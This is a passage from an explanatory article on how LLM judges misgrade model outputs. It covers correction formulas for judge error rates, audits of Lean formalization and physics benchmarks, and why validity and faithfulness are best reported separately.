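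*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was almost useless on Gemma's answers, where 1 − f − m was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false result, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points.

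Judges may also favour text from their own model family. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) therefore recommends a judge from a different family when comparing vendors. Errors in reference answers can also affect some systems more than others, which is why correcting SQL references could change the ranking.

### What a rejection means

People often read the gap between valid and accepted outputs as the model's error rate. To see when that is reasonable, let *e* be the share of valid outputs that are wrong. The judge rejects e(1 − m) of the valid outputs correctly and (1 − e)f by mistake, so the share of its rejections that are real errors is:

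e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Here is what happens to 1,000 valid outputs when *m* and *f* are both 10%:

| Wrong outputs | Wrong and rejected | Correct but rejected | Real errors among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the model's errors fall by a factor of 30, but the number of rejections falls only from 340 to 108. A model that made no errors would still have 100 outputs rejected.

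### Two models newer than their judge

Zhang and colleagues ran into this when they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on their 227 textbook statements. Each model had one attempt per statement and no tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge, because Gemini-2.5-Pro was unavailable. The new models compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% for each. The table compares them with GPT-5.2's own translations under the same judge:

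| System | Compiled | Accepted | Rejected | Real errors among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 47 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 198 | 134 | 64 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

The last column comes from human reviewers for the agent and from a two-stage AI review for the others. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean and the textbooks, first decided whether each rejection came from a translation error, a mistake by the judge or a defective textbook statement. GPT-6.1 Sol then examined the output and Opus's verdict. If only one of the two models found a translation error, GPT-6.1 Sol made the final decision after seeing both opinions.

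For the new models, the review found translation errors in only 4 of 54 rejections. Of the other 50, it attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to defective statements and 7 to a mixture of both.

One of the real errors was in Opus's version of a theorem that counts the abelian groups of order *n*. Opus's Lean code compared the groups using the wrong multiplication, so they all counted as the same group. The statement therefore implied that there is only one abelian group of order 4, but there are two.

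Many of the judge's mistakes were inconsistencies. For example, one textbook exercise states that two continuous maps from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is Hausdorff (any two distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods). This is an error in the book, because Y, not X, must be Hausdorff. Astra and Opus both translated the exercise literally. GPT-5.2 gave Astra's version 4 out of 10 because of the error, but gave Opus's nearly identical version 10.

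Zhang and colleagues tested the review on the 69 human-labelled rejections mentioned earlier, with the labels hidden. It flagged 47 of the 57 that the human majority considered unfaithful and cleared 8 of the 12 that the majority considered faithful. It missed about one error in six, and adjusting for this raises the error count from four to about five. Counting every output that either AI reviewer flagged would raise it to eight, which is still only 15% of the rejections.

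The reviewers' verdicts warrant caution. Opus reviewed its own translations, and GPT-6.1 Sol comes from the same company as Astra. Nearly all the labelled outputs came from the older GPT-5.2 agent, whose errors may be easier to find. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on either reviewer. In nine cases where the GPT-5.2 judge accepted one new model's translation and rejected the other's, a Lean proof showed that the two statements are equivalent. Equivalent statements can in principle express different claims, but it seems unlikely that the judge was right about both translations in all nine cases.

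Nobody reviewed the 378 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the new models' total error rates are unknown. If GPT-5.2 missed half of their errors, about five of the accepted translations are wrong. For 40 to be wrong, it must have missed nearly 90% of the errors, a far larger share than it missed of the agent's, though strong models may make subtler mistakes. The textbooks are also public, so both new models may have seen the statements in training.

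Even so, the gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points for these models come mostly from GPT-5.2's mistakes as judge and from defects in the textbooks. If the models had made none of the errors that the review found, and the judge had accepted the corrected versions, their scores would have risen only to 83.7% and 84.6%. For most of the eight older systems, by contrast, the gaps came mainly from translation errors. For stronger models, the gap can therefore reflect the judge's performance more than the model's.

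Asking the judge again does not solve the problem. When it graded each rejected output five more times, the majority verdict was still to reject 37 of the 50 outputs that the review had cleared, and to accept two of the four that had real errors. Counting only the rejections that Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with raised the share of real errors among them from 7% to only 12%.

Physics benchmarks, which ask for a final answer instead of a formal artefact, show the same pattern. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. On three of the benchmarks, 148 of 152 such failures came from the grader or the question. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal. The model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%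 after corrections, but the corrected test kept only 116 of the 202 questions, so its difficulty may have changed too. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), several of GPT-6 Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions.

### Faulty problems push scores both ways

When people supply the Lean statements and a model only has to prove them, the kernel check is rarely wrong, but faulty statements still distort the score. An unprovable statement counts as a failure for every model. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems, one prover gained three passes and the other gained two. A weakened statement raises the score, because a model gets full credit for proving an easier theorem. Pass rates fell when the same team ran provers on a version of the ProofNet benchmark in which people had repaired such statements. The two effects can partly cancel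 out, so a plausible total score is not evidence that the problems are sound.

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, measured both effects on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems with Lean versions. They corrected more than 300 Lean statements, including 16 that were unprovable. They also tested a pipeline in which one model translates the English problem into Lean and another proves the translated statement, as an AI system would have to do in a real competition.

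They released two corrected versions of the benchmark. One keeps the answer in the problem, so the model only has to prove it. The other uses the competition wording, so the model may have to find the answer as well. These are the results on the 244 test problems with Kimina's translator and the prover Goedel-Prover-V2:

| Version | Prover alone | Pipeline, any proof counts | Pipeline, heavily simplified problems don't count |
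|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, answer given | 74.2% | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, competition wording | 72.5% | 65.6% | 61.5% |

The prover's score fell because many of the original Lean statements were too easy. It solved 42 of 45 heavily simplified problems before the corrections and 36 afterwards. However, after the corrections it solved 8 of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable.

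In the last column, the corrections raised the score by as much as 20.5 points, although the two models stayed the same. Many of the original problems did not match the competition problems they came from, so a proof could earn no credit even when the translator and the prover both worked correctly. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 40% to 70%, but the 40% appears to come from a different prover. These models are now old, so the size of the shift matters more than the scores.

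The study also compared an LLM judge with Lean experts. When the translator Herald had 128 attempts at each original test problem, its accuracy was 97.5% according to the judge and 62.7% according to the experts. Part of the difference comes from the procedure, because the experts read only the first translation that compiled, while the judge apparently had up to 128 chances to find an acceptable one. With a single attempt, the judge was too strict. It accepted 58.6% of Kimina's translations while the experts accepted 88.1%, so it must have rejected at least a third of the correct ones. The same kind of judge can therefore make a translator look much better or much worse than it is, depending on the number of attempts.

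### Estimating the error rates from human labels

The correction formula uses *m* and *f*. To estimate them, people label a random sample of outputs, and the judge grades the same ones. The share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts estimates *m*, and the share of correct outputs that it rejects estimates *f*.

In Zhang and colleagues' audit of the AI system Aristotle, for example, people considered 47 translations faithful, and the two-judge rule rejected 3 of them, so *f* is about 6%. Six of the translations that compiled were unfaithful, and the rule accepted 2, so *m* is about 33%. With such small numbers, the 95% interval is about 2% to 17% for *f* and about 10% to 70% for *m*. A good system makes few errors from which to estimate *m*, but *m* also has little effect on its score.

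In the notation used here, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately:

[a(1 − a)/n + s²f(1 − f)/n₁ + (1 − s)²m(1 − m)/n₀] / (1 − f − m)²

Here *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, n₁ is the number of labelled outputs that are correct, and n₀ is the number that are wrong. Suppose the score of 80% came from 1,000 outputs, and people labelled another 200 and found 176 correct and 24 wrong. With m = 0.05 and f = 0.10, the corrected score is 88%, give or take about 6 points, and most of that uncertainty comes from *f*.

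But people could also count the correct outputs among the 200 they labelled, which would give 88%, give or take 4.5 points, without using the judge. Lee and colleagues likewise found that on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat a plain count of the human labels.

The correction is more useful if *m* and *f* carry over to other models, since one set of labels can then serve for many evaluations. In Fiedler's biology test, they did not carry over. Fiedler recommends labelling some outputs from every model and publishing the judge's error rates for each. If labels exist for every model, a method called PPI++ can combine them with the judge's verdicts. It takes the share of correct outputs in the labelled sample and adjusts it by comparing the judge's verdicts on that sample with its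 verdicts on the rest. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less accurate. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

The sample needs to include both accepted and rejected outputs. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), an expert read 138 translations that the judges had accepted and overturned 3. This is good evidence about the accepted translations, but it cannot show how many faithful translations the judges rejected. An audit of only the rejected answers, like most of the physics audit, cannot find answers that were wrongly accepted, so it can only raise a score.

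Human labels also contain errors. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that merging the verdicts of people who disagree into one label can make an LLM judge appear to match or surpass them. Publishing the individual verdicts alongside the merged label is safer.

Error rates can also help test a ranking. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, estimated its automatic grader's error rates from 1,356 human labels and recalculated the results 500 times with random errors at those rates. The top two models never changed places, and the only swaps were between models less than 0.4 points apart. But the simulation used the same error rates for every model, so it could not have detected a grader's bias towards one of them.

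### Why validity needs its own figure

Zhang and colleagues advise reporting validity and faithfulness separately. One statistical reason is that the compiler rejects every invalid output, so the judge's false acceptances can occur only among valid ones. The correction therefore works best on the valid outputs alone. Multiplying the corrected result by the share of outputs that are valid gives the overall share correct.

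A single score also hides differences that matter to users. Suppose two systems each have 60% of their outputs accepted, with m = 0.05 and f = 0.10 among valid outputs:

| System | Valid | Accepted, of all outputs | Correct, of all outputs | Wrong, of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 60% | 65% | 35% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 66% | 5% |

The two systems produce correct outputs about equally often. But the compiler reports most of B's failures, so the user can try again or ask a person for help. A always gives the user a valid output, but more than a third of these outputs are wrong.
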